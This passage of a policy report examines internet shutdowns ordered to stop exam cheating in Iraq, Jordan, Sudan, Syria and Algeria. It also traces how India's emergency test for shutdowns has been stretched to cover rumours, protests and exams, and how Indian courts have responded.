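Jordan's regulator said it had blocked apps "in coordination" with the education ministry. The Jordanian Open Source Association replied that only a judicial authority or a public prosecutor may order such a block, and that no law lets the education ministry ask the regulator for one. Sudan came closest to an ordinary legal procedure, because the public prosecutor issued the order after requests from the education and interior ministries. A consumer protection association still filed a complaint against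 the telecom companies over the first shutdown.

None of these grounds is a condition set in law that an outsider could check. A judge can at least check whether a riot was happening. But where the condition for a shutdown is a request from the education ministry, the ministry can meet that condition at any time by asking, and exams are held every year.

### The governments' case

The case for exam shutdowns is stronger than campaigners against them usually acknowledge. A leak can ruin months of work for honest candidates, who lose out whenever others have seen the paper, and families can't easily protect themselves against this. Algeria had to repeat papers on a huge scale in 2016, and Iraq had to postpone its maths exams in June 2022 after the questions leaked. These exams often decide who goes to university, and in Iraq's sixth grade they decide who stays in school.

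The disruption can also be modest. During Iraq's first round of middle school exams in 2026, the internet was off for a total of 12 hours if the cut ran in full on all eight exam days. Those hours were spread over almost four weeks and all fell before 7:30 in the morning. People had warning, though only a day ahead. Even SMEX acknowledges that some Iraqi parents and teachers support the cuts.

Estimates of the economic damage differ too much to settle the argument. Kreitem uses an Internet Society calculator, which estimates that a 24-hour shutdown costs Iraq about $4.2 million. At that rate, a 90-minute cut would cost roughly $260,000. NetBlocks' *Iraq shuts down internet to prevent cheating in national science exams* (2019) estimated a loss of $10 million for each exam, with cuts of about two hours. Per hour, that is nearly 30 times the calculator's estimate.

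National averages also don't show how badly the cuts affect people who need the internet during exam hours. The founder of a Sudanese app that connects patients with nearby hospitals said that most ambulance requests come in the morning. During the exam cuts, patients had to phone instead and waited longer, and the company lost 20 per cent of its customers because they could not get through. According to Cupler, disruption during Jordan's 2021 exams slowed Covid vaccinations because staff could not open the registration data and crowds built up at the centres.

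### Whether the cuts prevent cheating

No government appears to have published results that would show whether its shutdowns work. Access Now's *Tell governments* (2026) says there is no evidence that they do. Cloudflare's *Exam time means Internet disruptions in Syria, Sudan and Algeria* more cautiously calls their effectiveness unclear, which better reflects what is known.

Critics point to leaks that happened anyway. In 2021 Sudan had to reschedule its Islamic Studies exam after the paper leaked, despite daily internet cuts. The same year, Algeria charged 77 students with publishing exam questions and answers. These cases show that shutdowns can't stop every leak, but without the shutdowns there might have been more leaks, or the same ones might have reached more candidates.

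The governments' best evidence is the timing of the old Syrian leaks. If questions really did appear online 30 to 60 minutes before each exam, a cut that covers that hour should stop most people from seeing them. But leakers who have the questions the night before can adapt by posting them before the internet goes off at six. After the Iraqi maths leak of 2022, the authorities arrested several education ministry employees, and such insiders may well have the papers long before dawn. Critics quoted in Shafaq News' *Iraq’s reduced internet shutdown during exams sparks debate over effectiveness* (2026) similarly say the real problem is weak oversight inside official institutions.

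People can still communicate during a shutdown. Al-Ithawi told SMEX that Iraqis rely heavily on electronic SIM cards with foreign roaming to get online. Phone calls and earpieces usually still work, and Syria's decision to cut calls in 2024 suggests that officials there knew this. In Uzbekistan, where calls also stayed on, some candidates took their phones apart and carried the pieces into the exam hall in different pockets, according to Eurasianet.

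Exam seasons without a shutdown could help test whether shutdowns reduce cheating. Jordan had one in 2023, and Iraq's primary schools had one in 2024. A ministry could compare the number of leaks or look for suspicious jumps in marks, but none seems to have published such a comparison. Syria's exams director said that no questions leaked in 2026, when about 830,000 candidates took part (Hassan, 2026, *مدير الامتحانات بوزارة التربية*). This is encouraging if the internet did stay on, but an exams director would be expected to say it.

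Exam shutdowns probably delay some last-minute leaks. They are much less likely to stop organised cheating, the kind that forces a country to hold an exam again. Some other measures deal with organised cheating more directly, without taking the rest of the country offline. The Syrian Future Movement notes that South Korea keeps the people who write its exam questions in closed facilities for up to 38 days. Morocco bars students for up to a year if they are found with a phone at an exam site, and it has hired special inspectors.

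### Where the practice has shrunk

Iraq's cuts have become shorter since 2023, though not shorter than all earlier ones. Two-hour cuts were already normal in 2018, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet.

| Iraq, outside the Kurdistan Region | Hours of the cut | Length | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2015 | 5:00–8:00 | 3 hours | Benton |
| May–July 2018 | 7:00–9:00 | 2 hours | Rudaw |
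| June 2023 | 4:00–8:00 | 4 hours | NetBlocks |
| September 2023 | 4:00–7:00 | 3 hours | Shafaq News |
| May 2025 | 6:00–8:00 | 2 hours | Kreitem |
| May 2026 | 6:00–7:30 | 90 minutes | Internet Society |
| August 2026 | 6:20–7:10 | 50 minutes | Internet Society |

Shorter cuts can still add up to more time offline. In the second round of middle school exams in 2026, a 50-minute cut for each of the 15 exams comes to 12.5 hours, slightly more than the 12 hours for the eight exams in the first round.

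On at least one day, the expected shutdown did not show up in measurements. Traffic did not fall substantially on 28 June 2026 (printed as July in the log), during the vocational exams. Internet Society (2026) concluded that the shutdown had probably not happened, but nobody has explained why.

Jordan's restrictions have varied from year to year. In 2016 the education ministry installed expensive jammers in exam halls but never used them, because they needed specialist technicians and could harm people with some heart conditions. Jordan didn't block apps in 2023 but did so again in 2024. In 2025, Access Now reported, the regulator cut internet service from a few cell towers near exam centres for about 90 minutes a day, while calls and texts still worked. Sudan announced a shutdown for its exams in December 2024, but there were no reports that it happened.

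Access Now, SMEX and the Internet Society run a joint campaign called #NoExamShutdown. They publish exam dates, collect stories from people who lost service and write open letters to governments. In Iraq, the 2023 shutdowns went ahead despite Access Now's letter to the prime minister. In Algeria, Access Now thinks public pressure and advocacy may have contributed to the government's move to blocking apps.

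Money and inconvenience may have mattered more. Algeria's education minister has said the government would adopt alternatives if they did not harm businesses and merchants. Uday Al-Zamili, a member of the Iraqi parliament, told Shafaq News that the shorter hours came "from the heart of the street", because officials had seen people suffer.

The objections inside government have tended to come from communications ministries. Iraq's refused a shutdown in 2023, and Syria's apparently refused one in 2026. This makes sense, because they get the complaints about shutdowns that benefit education ministries. Al-Ithawi told SMEX that Iraq's communications ministry also has to pay up to $4 million in compensation to companies it has contracts with. But Al-Yasiri's refusal in Iraq lasted only until the cabinet met. Syria's communications ministry, if the Syrian Future Movement is right, offered the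 education ministry an alternative.

Sanad is now trying that in Iraq. Under the plan, the education minister would press a button at 7 a.m., a computer would pick questions at random from a bank of 4,000 to 5,000, and every school would print the paper at once, so there would be no packets to photograph on the way. The education and communications ministers discussed the system on 22 June 2026, according to وكالة نون الخبرية's *التربية والاتصالات تبحثان اعتماد منظومة رقمية لتوزيع الأسئلة الامتحانية دون قطع الإنترنت* (2026). The cuts resumed in late August. Schools would need a working connection at 7 a.m., but even the shortened cut lasts until 7:10.

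## How India's emergency test came to cover rumours and ordinary policing

Officials in Iraq and Algeria seldom name a law when they cut the internet for exams. Indian law requires an official to meet a written test before ordering a shutdown. The test is about emergencies, and its main phrases come from the Telegraph Act of 1885. Indian officials have nevertheless used it to justify shutdowns over rumours, a student protest and hateful messages that they only expected people to send.

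### Three laws and a two-step test

Before 2017, officials mostly ordered shutdowns under Section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which lets a local magistrate act in "urgent cases of nuisance or apprehended danger" (quoted in Sakunia, *3-Year-Old Supreme Court Order Restricting Internet Outages Is Ignored In India*, 2024). "Apprehended" means feared, so the danger need not have started. A magistrate could use the section to ban a march or to make phone companies switch off mobile data. In *Suspension of Telecom Services/Internet and Its Impact* (2021), the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology criticised these shutdowns as arbitrary and without adequate safeguards.

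The central government issued dedicated shutdown rules in August 2017 under Section 5(2) of the Telegraph Act, which sets a two-step test. The first step requires "the occurrence of any public emergency" or a need to act "in the interest of the public safety". At the second step, the official must consider the measure "necessary or expedient" for at least one of five grounds: India's sovereignty and integrity, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, or preventing incitement to an offence. The official must also put the reasons in writing. A riot would pass both steps, but a wave of shoplifting should fail the first because it would involve many offences but no public emergency.

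If the test is met, the government may stop "any message or class of messages". This sounds like a power to hold back particular telegrams, but a shutdown order in effect treats everything on a mobile network as one class. SFLC.in, a legal services organisation that tracks Indian shutdowns, says the Supreme Court held in a 1990s case that the section was for targeted interception, not for blanket shutdowns. But that case was about phone tapping, so the point about shutdowns is probably SFLC.in's own inference.

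Under the 2017 rules, a shutdown normally needed an order from the home secretary of the central government or of a state. In urgent cases a joint secretary could issue the order, but it lapsed unless the home secretary confirmed it within 24 hours. A committee of three senior officials then had five days to check the order against Section 5(2). The rules did not limit how long a shutdown could last.

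Section 20(2)(b) of the Telecommunications Act 2023 has since replaced Section 5(2), leaving the emergency test almost unchanged. It keeps both steps of the test, according to PRS Legislative Research's *2024 Draft Telecom Rules on Interception, Temporary Suspension of Services*. New shutdown rules under the section took effect on 22 November 2024.

Section 144 has also been replaced, by Section 163 of the new criminal procedure code. Officials in Kashmir used Section 163 in 2025 to ban unauthorised VPNs, which people use to get round blocks. The Wire reports that phone searches for banned apps led to around 800 arrests.

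### Who decides what an emergency is

None of these laws defines a public emergency. When the parliamentary committee asked for a definition, the telecommunications department referred it to Section 5(2), which uses the term without defining it. A Home Ministry witness said the term came from the telecommunications department's Act, and that the department would have to search the Act for an explanation.

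The ministry relied in writing on a 1976 Supreme Court ruling. The judges said that "public emergency" and "public safety" appear to "take colour from each other". They also said that an emergency is a situation that raises problems about the listed grounds, such as public order.

This reading narrows the law by stopping officials from treating public safety as a much easier test than emergency. But it also allows an emergency to be defined as anything that raises a problem of public order, so an official who finds such a problem has passed both steps at once.

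The Supreme Court offered a better test in 2020, when it said that public emergencies include events that may involve "widespread risk" of injury to the public or destruction of property. That would cover a riot but not normally a fight between two families. SFLC.in points out that the 2024 rules still leave officials wide discretion to decide what threatens public order.

### What the Supreme Court required in 2020

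In August 2019 the authorities restricted internet access and travel in Jammu and Kashmir, citing national security and public order. The journalist Anuradha Bhasin challenged the restrictions, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* on 10 January 2020. The judges held that the constitution protects online speech and trade. They did not decide whether internet access is itself a fundamental right, because none of the lawyers had argued that it was. They left the Kashmir restrictions in place and told the government to review its orders against new standards.

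The 2024 rules adopted much of the ruling.

| What the court required | What the 2024 rules provide |
| --- | --- |
| Officials publish every order, so that people can challenge it | A duty to publish, with no set manner of doing so |
| Orders give reasons | Orders must "clearly state the reasons" |
| No indefinite shutdowns | A specified duration of at most 15 days |
| A proportionate measure, with no less intrusive remedy available | A defined area and type of service, limited to what the stated reasons require |
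| Review every seven working days, until the rules dealt with it | Review by a committee of senior officials |

An earlier amendment, made in November 2020, introduced the 15-day limit. The parliamentary committee says the same amendment included a duty to publish, but PRS Legislative Research finds no such duty in the old rules. In its letter to the states, the government attributed the duty to the Supreme Court, so before 2024 it probably came only from the Court's ruling.

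The limit applies to each order, and officials can issue another when one expires. The north-eastern state of Manipur renewed its shutdown every five days for months in 2023. The parliamentary committee had warned in 2021 that repeated extensions gave state governments room to misuse the rules.

Review is also a limited check, because the state-level reviewers are the chief secretary, the law secretary and one other secretary, who all work for the government that ordered the shutdown. An official from the state of Bihar told the parliamentary committee that the law secretary is a judge on secondment, which makes review "a sort of judicial check". That may help in some states, but Rajasthan's government admitted in reply to a 2022 information request that its reviewers only received and approved orders. The draft of the 2024 rules kept the same reviewers and did not require them to publish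 their findings, although the Supreme Court had said in 2024 that they must.

The ruling did not reach everyone who had to apply it. Eight months later, Meghalaya's government said in response to an information request that it was "not aware" of the decision, because nobody had sent it a copy. In March 2023, the district magistrate of Howrah, in West Bengal, shut down the internet for a day under Section 144, more than five years after the telecom rules were supposed to replace it.

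### Routine policing and missing records

The parliamentary committee took evidence in 2020 and reported in December 2021. It found that officials had no criteria for judging whether a shutdown was justified, and that orders depended on district officers' subjective judgement. Governments were reportedly using shutdowns for "routine policing and even administrative purposes", including defusing local crime and preventing exam cheating. The committee wrote that such purposes "certainly do not amount to a 'Public Emergency'", and concluded that officials had grossly misused the rules.

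The committee could not check how common these uses were, so the word "reportedly" is important. Neither the Home Ministry nor the telecommunications department kept records of the shutdowns that states ordered, and both said that policing was a matter for the states. The committee had to cite a media count of 518 shutdowns between January 2012 and March 2021, which it could not verify either. Its finding on routine policing is credible, but it rests on press reports and a few witnesses.

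The Home Ministry explained that the National Crime Records Bureau collects figures on communal riots but not on shutdowns, because a shutdown is not a crime. The central government therefore could not compare riots with the shutdowns meant to prevent them. Delhi had not set up a committee to review shutdown orders, and the telecommunications department didn't know which states had, or how many orders the committees had overturned.

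In November 2020 some committee members tried to stop the inquiry, arguing that shutdowns were day-to-day ministry business, but the chairman, Shashi Tharoor, refused to let them vote on it. A year later the committee adopted its report with slight changes. It asked for a legal definition of public emergency, a public database of orders, and retired judges and other outsiders on the review committees. PRS Legislative Research found that the draft of the 2024 rules included neither the database nor the outside members.

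### Orders against rumours

Manipur's shutdown orders of November 2023 came closest to responding to a real emergency. Ethnic violence had begun there in May, and Sakunia puts the reported deaths at 175 in eight months. The orders of 8 and 23 November gave the same reason, which SFLC.in quotes in the Internet Society's *Unlawful Expansion of Internet Shutdown Powers in India* (2025): "There is apprehension that some anti-social elements might use social media extensively" to spread hate speech and images that would inflame the public.

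These orders probably pass both steps of the test. The killings were a public emergency, and hate messages sent during them could well incite more. But the word "apprehension" is a problem because nobody can disprove a fear about what people might post, so the state can give the same reason for every new order. By November it had been repeating such reasons for six months, and the second order gave the same one as the first.

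Bihar went further and put rumours into its official procedure. In September 2017, six weeks after the central rules came out, the state told its officers that the relevant ground for a shutdown was "rumourmongering leading to possibility or instances of breach of public peace". A rumour and the possibility of a disturbance are enough to meet this ground, which makes it much easier to satisfy than the central test of a public emergency or a threat to public safety. The procedure does include safeguards, as officers must say that there is no other way to stop the messages, and banking, railway and government networks stay online. The parliamentary committee praised the procedure as a model without commenting on the rumour ground.

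On 27 March 2023 Bihar issued an order that also blocked a list of apps and websites. The list included Google+, Viber and WeChat, which SFLC.in says no longer existed in India. SFLC.in argues that blocking apps went beyond the 2024 rules, but the order predates them, and the Telegraph Act's phrase "class of messages" arguably fits a list of apps better than a whole network. The outdated names suggest that someone copied the list from an old order. The legal test requires an official to be satisfied that the measure is needed, and an official who names a defunct social network has probably not asked which services were spreading the danger that day.

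In February 2025 the police superintendent of Jamui, a district in Bihar, suspended internet services to stop rumours from spreading on social media. The order named no law, according to SFLC.in. Under the 2017 rules, the home secretary decided whether to order a shutdown, and an officer had to be at least a superintendent to pass the order on to phone companies. A rumour can meet the test only if it seriously endangers something like public order. The superintendent seems to have treated stopping rumours as reason enough, which is close to what the parliamentary committee had called routine policing.

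Uttar Pradesh's home secretary had the authority to order a shutdown in Bareilly district on 2 October 2025, but cited the wrong law. The order invoked Section 7 of the Telegraph Act, which lets the central government make rules but does not authorise suspensions. It also cited the 2017 rules, which the government had replaced more than ten months earlier. SFLC.in finds that orders from this period often rely on phrases such as "serious apprehension of breach of public peace and tranquillity". This sounds much more like Section 144's "apprehended danger" than a test that first requires a public emergency. Officials still seem to write orders in the language of the older law's looser standard.

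SFLC.in thinks citing the repealed law lets states avoid the new safeguards. That is only partly true, because the test is nearly the same in both Acts, and the 15-day limit and the court-imposed duty to publish orders already applied under the old rules. But anyone who wants to challenge an order must first work out which law it rests on.

Assam also kept citing the old law. The authorities cut the internet across Baksa district in October 2025, in two more districts in December, and in Kokrajhar and Chirang in January 2026. Each time they said they feared inflammatory messages and misinformation. There had been violence between communities, so the state could at least argue that it met the first step of the test. But its orders applied "with immediate effect and until further orders", which breaks the rule against indefinite shutdowns. The January shutdown lasted four days, well under the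 limit, but people in Kokrajhar couldn't have known on the first morning how long it would last. Phone calls and fixed broadband kept working throughout, so the messages that worried officials could still get through, while people who relied on mobile data lost their connection.

### Following the new law more closely

Some orders cite the right Act, and these better show what the law permits. In early December 2025, people in Odisha's Malkangiri district found the body of a woman from the Koya tribal community. On 7 December, members of the community attacked a village whose residents they blamed for her death. The next evening the state suspended the internet under Section 20(2)(b), saying that people were using WhatsApp, Facebook and X to spread false and provocative messages. This order had a much firmer basis than the one in Jamui because an attack had already happened.

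The state then extended the shutdown six times, by 12 to 36 hours each time, and published none of the seven orders on its official page, according to SFLC.in. Within a week, the situation had reportedly settled, and the stated reason had changed to preventing "any resurgence of violence". Violence can resume in a district that has been calm for several days, so this reason doesn't establish when a shutdown should end.

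Jammu and Kashmir's shutdown orders have become more precise. Those from early 2025 cite the exact rule, name individual cell towers or a radius in kilometres, and distinguish slow 2G service from faster data. But they still justify the cuts with "anti-national elements" and misuse of social media, the same vague reasons given in earlier years.

Even so, the number of shutdowns in India fell to 65 in 2025, the lowest since 2017, according to Access Now figures reported by The Wire. Officials can evidently use the power less often while the range of accepted reasons stays wide.

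### Central Delhi, July and October 2026

On 20 June 2026 a movement called the Cockroach Janta Party began a protest at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi. It wanted the education minister to resign over a leak of papers for NEET, the national medical entrance exam. According to Jha's *PIL before Delhi High Court challenges internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar*, the Home Ministry issued six orders between 17 and 23 July suspending mobile internet within about 1.5 kilometres of the site. The ministry used Section 20(2)(b) and the 2024 rules, so the central government was applying its own new law.

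*Plea against Internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar withdrawn from Delhi HC* (The Pioneer, 2026) quotes the orders as saying the suspension was necessary "in the interest of public safety and averting public emergency". The Act refers to the occurrence of a public emergency, and an emergency that officials are still averting has not occurred. That leaves public safety, which the 1976 ruling puts on roughly the same level as an emergency. A crowd that stays in the middle of a capital for a month can become dangerous, and the ministry may have had specific intelligence. But SFLC.in, which challenged the orders in court, said they only repeated the Act's phrases and gave no facts. In *Home Ministry orders suspension of mobile internet services near Jantar Mantar* (IANS, 2026), an official said the aim on 23 July was to maintain public order. Public order is one of the listed grounds, so this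 reason addresses the second step of the test but hardly the first.

The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, also complained on 20 July that the government had not made any order public (Hindustan Times' *Govt ordered mobile internet shutdown till 6 pm around Jantar Mantar* (2026)). SFLC.in said that an under-secretary had issued the orders, although the rules require a much more senior official. On 23 July the ministry extended the suspension to 4.30 p.m. and then, in another order, to midnight. Hindustan Times' *Delhi sees its longest internet shutdown during students protest* (2026) called the shutdown the capital's longest.

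No court decided whether averting an emergency is enough. The education minister stepped down on 25 July, the protest ended, and service returned. SFLC.in withdrew its petition two days later. Short shutdowns often escape judgment because they end before a court can hear the case.

In October the ministry used the power again, before a planned protest had begun. Business Standard's *Internet shutdown within 4 kms of Jantar Mantar for 24 hrs* (2026) cited police sources who said that mobile internet within four kilometres of the site would be cut for 24 hours from 10 p.m. on 9 October, the night before the protest. That area is about seven times the size of July's. The ministry also suspended mobile internet within 500 metres of eight other sites from noon to 10 p.m. on the day of the protest (Hindustan Times' *Not just Jantar Mantar, internet suspended at 8 other locations* (2026)). This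 time the home secretary, Govind Mohan, approved the order for these eight sites, so the complaint about the approving official's rank does not apply to it.

Circles of 500 metres are much narrower than Assam's district-wide shutdowns, and they meet the rules' requirement for a defined area. But a small circle around a protest site mostly cuts off the protesters. Limits on area protect bystanders but don't stop officials from using an emergency power against a demonstration that may be entirely peaceful.

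### The government's defence

The Home Ministry told the parliamentary committee that criminals can spread rumours much faster and more widely online, and that shutdowns are preventive. When the committee asked how anyone could measure their success, the ministry's witness pointed to the recent Delhi riots and the number of "incendiary and provocative messages" then circulating on social media. The witness said that police in such times judge a shutdown "well worth the trouble" because it prevents a larger harm, but admitted that this judgement came from experience and might be "slightly subjective".

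Delhi's riots are an odd example because they took place in February 2020, and the ministry listed only two shutdown orders of its own, both from December 2019. Delhi's government said it had ordered none in two years, so the witness was apparently describing what a shutdown could have done.

Rumours are still a serious argument for shutdowns, because false messages can bring a mob together within an hour, and a law that made police wait for the first deaths would be a bad law. A Manipur official who defended that state's shutdown to Sakunia accepted that it had badly hurt the economy, but said rumours could easily have made a volatile situation worse. This is a good argument for a short shutdown in the first hours of a riot, but a much weaker one for the seventh order in Malkangiri or the sixth month in Manipur, by which time police have had a chance to try other measures.

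The ministry also said that officials use shutdowns only in the "rarest of rare cases". That fits Bihar, which told the committee that it had cut the internet three times in about two years, for no more than five days each time. But Jammu and Kashmir reported 93 orders since the *Anuradha Bhasin* ruling, which doesn't fit the ministry's description, even though 76 of them only confirmed earlier directions. Kerala had ordered no shutdowns since 2017, which shows that a large Indian state can go years without using the power, though Kerala may simply have had less unrest.

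### Whether shutdowns reduce violence

Neither ministry had studied whether shutdowns work. The committee concluded that no empirical proof showed shutdowns had been effective in controlling unrest, and that governments were relying on the assumptions of law enforcement agencies.

The Internet Freedom Foundation gave the committee contrary evidence, citing the researcher Jan Rydzak, whose empirical work found that shutdowns do not pacify protests and often unintentionally encourage violence. The proposed explanation is that a peaceful march needs a lot of coordination, such as a route, a time and stewards, while throwing stones needs very little. Violence is therefore the easier option when people can't coordinate.

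This is plausible but hard to test. Officials order shutdowns where they already expect trouble, so violence would tend to follow even if the shutdowns had no effect or helped a little. The committee declined to judge these claims. The same problem arises in Manipur. Access Now's Shruti Narayan calls the state a prime example of violence and disinformation continuing despite a record shutdown, which added up to about 5,000 hours in 2023. That is strong evidence that a shutdown can't end such a conflict by itself, but it doesn't show how many people would have died with the internet on.

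Shutdowns also stop corrections. Gayatri Malhotra, a lawyer at the Internet Freedom Foundation, told Sakunia that shutdowns may make false stories more damaging, because people lose the means to check them. A rumour already spreading by word of mouth or phone call will continue, while a police denial posted online will reach hardly anyone. The net effect probably depends on timing, since a shutdown may do some good before a rumour has spread but is more likely to do harm afterwards.

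A better test would compare districts with similar tensions where one home secretary ordered a shutdown and another did not. That would require a central record of shutdown orders, which India lacked. In 2021 the committee asked the government for both that record and a thorough study of whether shutdowns work. It followed up in February 2023 with *Action Taken by the Government on the Observations/Recommendations of the Committee* (2023). Internet Freedom Foundation's *Standing Committee on IT highlights lack of action taken by the Government* reports that the committee criticised the government's lack of action.

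## Exam shutdowns in India and what the courts did about them

Indian states have cut mobile internet for exams since at least 2016, mostly for tests that decide who gets a government job. These shutdowns are much harder to justify under India's emergency test than those meant to prevent a riot, for which officials have some argument because a rumour can start one.

### Why cheating fails the test

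Cheating is neither a public emergency nor a threat to public safety, so an order to shut down the internet for an exam fails the first step of the test. Selling a leaked paper may incite an offence, which is one of the grounds at the second step, but that step applies only if the first is met.

The states' best argument is indirect. A leak can force a government to cancel an exam, and thousands of angry candidates may then protest. But people may protest about almost any administrative failure, so the same argument could justify a shutdown for almost any of them.

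Internet Freedom Foundation's *An incremental victory in the Rajasthan HC against internet shutdowns* recounts a 2018 lawsuit in Rajasthan, a state in north-western India. Dhirendra Singh Rajpurohit, who runs a hardware store in Jodhpur, sued after internet shutdowns for a police recruitment exam disrupted his work. The state resisted at first, then filed an affidavit saying that exam shutdowns fall under neither "public safety" nor "public emergency", according to SFLC.in's *Home Department, State of Rajasthan* (2018). It also promised to order no more of them. With that promise, the High Court closed the case on 28 November 2018 without having to decide whether cheating could justify a shutdown.

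### From Gujarat to Rajasthan

In the earliest known exam shutdown in India, the state of Gujarat blocked mobile internet for four hours on 28 February 2016 during a recruitment exam for revenue accountants (Zee News, *Mobile internet services blocked for 4 hours in Gujarat*, 2016). In October the state ordered another four-hour cut, for a clerks' exam with 767,000 candidates, but revoked the order within hours (NDTV, *Gujarat Bans Mobile Internet For Clerk Exam, Revokes Order Hours Later*, 2016). The opposition Aam Aadmi Party had called it a ploy to stop people watching a rally by its leader on their phones. Business Standard (2016) noted that the rally was in the afternoon and that service was due back by 2 p.m., so the exam was probably the real reason.

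SFLC.in's *Software Freedom Law Center, India Versus State of Arunachal Pradesh* (2022), a petition to the Supreme Court, lists 12 exam shutdowns between then and October 2021, totalling more than 71 hours. Rajasthan ordered seven of them. Only one of the 12, in West Bengal, was for a school exam.

Recruitment exams are politically risky because so many people compete for secure jobs. About 1.56 million people sat Rajasthan's exam for village land-records officers in October 2021, according to The Siasat Daily's *Internet shuts for 2 days in Rajasthan for Patwari recruitment exam*. At that scale, a leaked paper is worth a lot of money, and a cancelled exam angers many voters. Rajasthan cut internet access for a police recruitment exam in July 2018 after cancelling an earlier round held in March, The Quint (2018) reported.

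The land-records exam was one of three for which Rajasthan cut the internet in September and October 2021, despite its promise to the High Court. Divisional commissioners, who each run a group of districts, issued the orders. Through a records request, SFLC.in found a blanket order from September 2017 that gave them this power. The 2017 rules let officials below the home secretary act only in "unavoidable circumstances", a description that fits an exam poorly because the state sets the date itself.

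In October 2021 the High Court asked what authority the commissioners had acted under, and the state's lawyer asked for time to reply (DT Next's *'With what authority?'*). No ruling seems to have followed. In February 2023 a state recruitment board asked for 12-hour internet cuts in seven districts (Internet Society's *Internet suspended in Rajasthan, India, 24 February 2023* (2023)). In January 2024 a regional commissioner ordered a five-hour cut for a public service exam (Internet Society's *Internet suspended in Rajasthan, India, 7 January 2024* (2024)).

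### West Bengal, March 2022

On 3 March 2022 a senior official in West Bengal's home department suspended the internet in seven districts from 11 a.m. to 3.15 p.m. on seven days between 7 and 16 March. The order cited intelligence reports that people would use the internet for "unlawful activities". It didn't mention exams, but Scroll.in reported that the shutdown hours exactly matched those of the state's Class 10 exams. According to the order, the suspension did not stop communication in any way, because phone calls, text messages and newspapers were unaffected.

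A Calcutta resident, Ashlesh Biradar, challenged the order on 8 March with help from lawyers at the Internet Freedom Foundation, where he was a fellow. In court, the state's lawyer admitted that the order's aim was to prevent cheating (Singh and Mishra, *Internet Shutdowns to Prevent Cheating During Exams is a Disproportionate Measure*, 2022). The stated reason was a pretext, though unusually the real reason was more innocent. A strict legal test can encourage such pretexts, because an official who writes "cheating" has admitted that the test isn't met, while "unlawful activities" at least sounds like a matter of public safety.

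The Calcutta High Court stayed the order on 10 March, with four of the seven days still to come. It found that the official had used Section 144, the old public-order power, which did not allow him to suspend the internet without an order from a district magistrate. It also found no sign of a public emergency or a threat to public safety. The "intelligence" cited for the order was a letter saying that a few students had used WhatsApp or TikTok groups to cheat in 2019 and 2020. The judges added that the shutdown would disrupt banking, online teaching and business, and they left the state free to prevent cheating in other ways.

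According to Singh and Mishra, this was only the second time an Indian court had stayed a shutdown. It was also the first case in which a court saw the official review committee's findings while the shutdown was still in effect.

The final outcome was weaker. When the court closed the case, it noted that the telecom rules and the Supreme Court's rulings were binding, and said "we express hope" that the state would comply in future (Internet Society). West Bengal does not seem to have cut the internet for an exam since. But a year later, in the Howrah shutdown, one of its magistrates still used Section 144 to suspend the internet.

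### Assam, September 2024

The stay did not deter the north-eastern state of Assam, which is under a different high court. On 21 August 2022, five months after the Calcutta decision, Assam cut mobile internet for more than eight hours while nearly 1.4 million applicants took part in a recruitment drive for state jobs (Deccan Herald's *Assam government shuts mobile internet for free and fair recruitment, people infuriated*). It did so again a week later but left the internet on for the last exam day, 11 September, which makes it harder to argue that the earlier cuts were unavoidable.

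Assam's next big exam, on Sunday 15 September 2024, had 1,123,204 candidates at 2,305 centres. The state suspended mobile internet from 10 a.m. to 1.30 p.m. to ensure a fair exam. These hours come from a notice that circulated the day before, though the Internet Society also gives different ones. With only a day's notice, there was almost no time to challenge the shutdown in court, and no court seems to have ruled on it.

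The Internet Society's record also reproduces posts from angry members of the public. One person alleged that the exam paper had leaked before the shutdown began, and that the 1.1 million candidates were competing for about 3,000 jobs. Another wrote that Uttar Pradesh had held a police exam for more than four million people without a statewide shutdown. An anonymous allegation is poor evidence of a leak. The comparison with Uttar Pradesh, if correct, is more useful because it suggests that even very large exams don't need a statewide shutdown.

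### Jharkhand, 21 and 22 September 2024

A week later the eastern state of Jharkhand, which has about 40 million people, held a recruitment exam for graduates over a weekend. Its home department suspended mobile data from 8 a.m. to 1.30 p.m. on both days. The state said this would prevent cheating and leaks, according to Bar & Bench's *Jharkhand High Court restrains State from suspending internet on exam days* (2024).

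Rajendra Krishna, who chaired the state's bar council, challenged the order, and the High Court heard him on the Saturday. The Jharkhand Story reported that the state's lawyer argued that the cut was a precaution and that the rest of the internet was working as before. The judges refused to stay the order because it was brief, affected only mobile internet and had not demonstrably harmed essential services. They did not decide whether a state could cut the internet for an exam, and gave Jharkhand four weeks to reply (Internet Society, 2024).

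Calling a mobile internet shutdown "partial" understates its effect. Singh and Mishra cite figures from India's telecom regulator showing that about 97 per cent of users go online through mobile phones or mobile data cards. The judges also weighed the inconvenience to the public against the state's wish to hold a proper exam, which is a much easier test for the state to meet than the emergency test.

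At 7.45 that evening, Krishna's phone company, Jio, texted him that the whole internet would be off on Sunday from 4 a.m. to 3.30 p.m., on the government's instructions. He asked for an urgent hearing, and the same two judges sat on Sunday. They found that the state had extended the shutdown to fixed broadband, fibre and leased lines (Jharkhand High Court, *Rajendra Krishna versus The State of Jharkhand*, 2024). The judges had let the first order stand because those services were still available.

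The judges summoned the home secretary, Vandana Dadel, and told her to bring her file. She said that intelligence about a plan to disrupt the exam had arrived around midnight, and that she had emailed the phone companies at about 1.30 a.m. to cut all internet service between 8 a.m. and 1.30 p.m. The court could not see how Jio had announced the shutdown at 7.45 the previous evening if the government had decided on it only after midnight. In her note in the file, Dadel mentioned "larger public interest" and the safety of students, but did not describe the intelligence or refer to the previous day's court order.

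The judges called this "a fraud played on this Court" and said it appeared to be criminal contempt. If there was new intelligence, they wrote, the state should have asked them to change their order. They took custody of the file, made the phone companies parties to the case and told them to produce every instruction from the state. They also ordered the companies to restore fixed-line service at once. They did not order mobile data restored, because the Saturday ruling had allowed that cut. Most people therefore presumably stayed offline until 1.30 p.m.

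The last paragraph of the order went further than any earlier Indian ruling on exams. While the case was pending, the state could not suspend any form of internet service "on the ground of conducting any examination" without the court's prior permission. In West Bengal, three exam days had passed by the time the court acted. Under the Jharkhand rule, the government has to go to court first, so even a short shutdown is reviewed before it begins. Exams are scheduled in advance, which gives the government time to apply. Judges might be too slow in a real emergency, though the Jharkhand judges sat on both days of a weekend.

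However, the rule depends on the reason the state gives. A government could avoid asking for permission by citing "unlawful activities", as West Bengal had done, and a challenger would then have to prove the shutdown's real purpose. The rule also lasts only as long as the case. The court listed the next hearing for 14 November 2024, and no later ruling seems to have been reported. If the case is still open in late 2026, Jharkhand still needs permission.

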